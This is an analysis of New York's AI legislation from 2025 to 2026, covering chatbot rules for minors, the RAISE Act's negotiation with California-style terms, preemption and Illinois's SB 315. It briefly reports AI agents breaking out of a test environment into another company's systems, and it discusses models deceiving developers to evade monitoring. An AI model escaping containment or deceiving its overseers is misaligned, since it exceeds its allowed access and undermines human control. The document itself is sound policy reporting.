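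Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, traces the rules to S5668 and S934, which she first introduced in 2024. The rules clearly resemble S5668, which also dealt with self-harm and required chatbots to be identified as artificial. They are less closely related to S934, which concerned warnings about accuracy rather than reminders that a chatbot is not human. The budget left out S5668's central idea, liability for harmful answers.

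Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on AI companions, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, five months after New York enacted its own in the budget. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws require a protocol for suicidal users, but only California's lets people harmed by a violation sue.

The same budget required businesses to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data. The rule took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge from the National Retail Federation. Like the rules on AI companions, it had no single legislative sponsor. In June 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban using personal data to set individual prices, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* notes that Hochul had until the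 end of the year to decide on it.

Michael Gianaris's S8420A, which Hochul signed on 11 December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose their use of AI-generated figures that look like real people ("synthetic performers"). An earlier Gianaris bill, S1228, had stalled in June. TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency* quotes a description of the law and a companion measure on dead performers as "first-in-the-nation legislation".

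All three of these 2025 laws require disclosure, and none creates a new right for consumers to sue. Leaving out that right may have helped them pass, since lawsuits were industry's main objection to S1169. But S934A also required only a notice, and it failed without getting an Assembly vote.

### Chatbots and children in 2026

The committee returned to chatbots at its first meeting of 2026, on 25 February. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) lists S7263 and a new Gonzalez bill, S9051, among the 11 bills the committee passed that day. S7263 seems to have stalled again, as neither Route Fifty nor MultiState includes it among the measures that passed both houses. The Assembly passed S9051 unanimously on 5 June, a few days after the Senate, and Hochul signed the final version, S9051B, on 28 October, a week before she was up for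 re-election.

From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer under-18s companion chatbots with any of 12 categories of "unsafe" features. *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026) lists many of them. Chatbots may not claim to be human, to have emotions or to be in a relationship with a child. They may not encourage self-harm, urge a child to keep secrets from parents or use flattery to keep a child engaged. The restrictions also apply to any user whose age the company has not confirmed, so adults will have to prove their age to use these features.

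Companies must offer at least one way to check users' ages that does not depend solely on a government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026).

Before the signing, the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that New York would be the first state to prohibit certain companion features for minors outright. On protecting children from chatbots more broadly, LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, calls New York only the latest state to adopt rules. New York's law specifies what a chatbot may not do, while California's September 2026 law makes developers assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit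 to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California now requires outside audits for children's chatbots; Gonzalez could not get an audit requirement for high-risk AI through New York's Assembly.

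## 2025 and 2026: the RAISE Act and the exchange with California

The RAISE Act deals with the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, whereas the New York AI Act dealt with companies that use AI to judge people. It also addresses much larger harms, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. In writing the RAISE Act, New York borrowed first from a bill that California's governor had vetoed and then from the milder law that California enacted a year later.

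The vetoed bill was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and given them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The thresholds, release ban and reporting deadline all reappeared in the RAISE Act. The 72-hour deadline, which New York's sponsors later presented as an improvement on California's law, had first appeared in SB 1047.

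### What the legislature passed

On 12 June 2025 the RAISE Act (S6953B) passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. It also counted smaller models as frontier models if they were trained on a frontier model's output and the computing cost more than $5 million.

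Before deploying a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and put safeguards in place. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training and testing.

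Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions New York later removed, but S6953B contains neither. The law firm probably worked from an earlier version, since Gounardes amended the bill twice in June. If so, the sponsors had given up both provisions before the bill reached Hochul.

### The negotiation with Hochul

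Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, before New York's legislature had sent the RAISE Act to Hochul. SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not ban the release of any model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

Hochul opened the talks with a near copy of SB 53 and treated it as a best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors rejected it, and the talks stalled for a time. The December deal kept California's text as its base, but the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, in place of California's 15 days. Developers must also report an incident when they reasonably believe one has happened. Their plans must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks,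 while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. The deal also created a new office that can make rules. The sponsors lost the ban on release and the test based on computing costs.

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The objection has some force, because S6953B did not define an "unreasonable" risk and a developer would have had to guess which risks a court might find unreasonable. Defining the term would also have solved that problem, but the deal removed the ban instead.

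The sponsors attributed the changes to lobbying. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes, says technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but does not break down the figure. Berman and Oberfield, both lawyers in private practice, also attribute Hochul's caution to pressure from technology companies, although the push for a 15-day deadline failed.

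Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the outcome because matching California reduces the "patchwork" of state rules. This is probably industry's best argument, since a company that offers the same model everywhere adds little safety by writing two sets of documents about it. But the argument supports a common text whether that text is strict or lenient.

Hochul signed S6953B on 19 December 2025 and the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article, replaced it with a new one and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. By its own terms, the original should have taken effect on 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement.

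The table compares the three texts. Its entries for SB 53 follow Cooley and, for the regulator, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
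| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
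| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, with the attorney general bringing cases |
| Rulemaking power | None | None comparable | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the safety frameworks and transparency reports in the two final laws identical, and they are, except for small wording changes by the sponsors.

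### Fewer incidents to report

The amended act keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to far fewer events. S6953B required developers to report near misses, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a critical failure of safety controls, if the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, unauthorised access to the weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The only kind of incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

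In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) lists the break-in among the events behind new calls for regulation. If S6953B had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as behaviour that no user had requested. Under the amended act, an incident like this with no injuries would be reportable only if the agents had deceived the company and the deception showed the greater risk.

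### One developer under both texts

Suppose a start-up has $50 million in annual revenue and has spent $200 million of investors' money on computing for the final training run of a single model. The run used more than 10^26 operations.

Under S6953B, it would have been a large developer, subject to all the duties: a published safety protocol, test records, safeguards, a yearly review, reports within 72 hours and the ban on deploying a model that was too risky. A first violation could have cost it up to $10 million. It would have avoided these duties only if it had spread the $200 million over several models that each cost less than $100 million, because then none of them would have been a frontier model.

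Under the amended act, the start-up is a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one. It must publish a short report with the model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not need to have a safety framework, register with the state or summarise its risk assessments. The attorney general can seek penalties under the act only from large developers, so the start-up faces none under the act if it breaches its duties. It becomes a large developer in the year after its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $500 million.

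City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors before they earn much, and that the original test would also have covered lower-revenue companies in countries such as China. The amended act is broader in one respect, because it no longer requires a model to cost $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass 10^26 operations for less than that, though most will have only the lighter duties.

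### Whether New York improved on SB 53

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Berman and Oberfield concluded that it goes no further in substance than SB 53. They are mostly right about what the laws require developers to do to make a model safe, because both let each company set its own risk thresholds and then hold it to them.

Gounardes has a better case on enforcement. New York gets reports sooner, can fine repeat offenders more and requires large developers to register and pay for their own oversight. DIGIT can also require more reporting and publication by rule, although that power probably does not extend to banning a release. California is stronger on whistleblowers, since SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks and the RAISE Act does not. The fines are modest in both states. New York's maximum of $3 million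 is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the fines.

Bores made a smaller claim than Gounardes, and one that is easier to defend. He said the deal had moved beyond SB 53 and shown that the California law was not the "ceiling" on AI safety.

### Preemption

Congress or the courts could still override these laws. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (Gonzalez, 2025) announced a letter opposing a Republican plan in the US House of Representatives to block most state and local AI laws for ten years. Gonzalez sent the letter, with 55 legislators' signatures, to Speaker Mike Johnson on 15 May 2025. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan that July, a margin too wide to credit much to any one letter. Gonzalez also said in the announcement that New York's 2024 law on government AI had become a model for other states, although three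 months earlier Hochul had signed the amendment that removed that law's rules on human review and impact assessments.

President Donald Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the order set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the order bans states from enforcing their AI laws, which overstates its legal effect. As Cooley notes, the New York and California laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

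Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Berman and Oberfield predicted that opponents would challenge it "early and often". The White House urged Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws. In June, a coalition of state lawmakers asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, a proposal to preempt those laws. The proposal was still a discussion draft in mid-November.

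Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of New York's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal standard with a 15-day deadline probably would not qualify.

### Preparing for January 2027

On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, who was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The office's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), a release from the governor's office. Large developers have until 1 January to register, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. They must name their contacts and, if privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for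 each day it operates in New York without filing.

Other penalties depend on Attorney General Letitia James. On 17 November she announced a unit of lawyers and technical experts, led by Cristy Phillips, to enforce the RAISE Act and the state's laws on chatbots and intimate deepfakes. The unit was still hiring then.

The public will learn little at first, because the act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law and DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymised totals, is not due until January 2028. DIGIT will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it, because no outsider has to check their reports. James's office has opened a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, which may help, but the act adds no protection for them.

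At the launch of a state research centre on 10 November, Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". The centre will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced models independently. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

### What Illinois took

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the bill's drafters modelled it on the laws of both California and New York. Two of its rules match New York's act and are absent from California's SB 53. The Senate-passed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, which the law firm Wilson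 Sonsini also describes as the same as New York's rule. The text also bars large developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, in almost the same words as New York's act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the penalties match New York's too.

Illinois followed California on whistleblowers, requiring large developers to run an internal channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously. It also kept California's weaker wording on safety plans, which must describe how a developer "approaches" risk. Much of what Illinois shares with New York, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the $500 million revenue test, originally came from California. New York mainly contributed the deadline, registration and higher fines for repeat violations.

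Illinois then enacted a requirement that neither New York nor California had, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two laws. The clause resembles one that Cooley attributes to the original RAISE Act, so it may come from an early New York draft, or from SB 1047, which also had an audit clause. Anthropic says in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was the first AI lab to support the bill.

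### The next round

In September 2026 Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models. At the end of October Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. Developers would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours.

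The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, a power that would restore some of what the sponsors gave up in 2025. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that recent incidents showed companies were racing to build more advanced systems faster than researchers were learning to make them safe.

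The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, because the legislature's two-year session ends in December. The bill would return to a spending test, but with a threshold of $1 billion over three years. That would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, but not a start-up that has spent $200 million.
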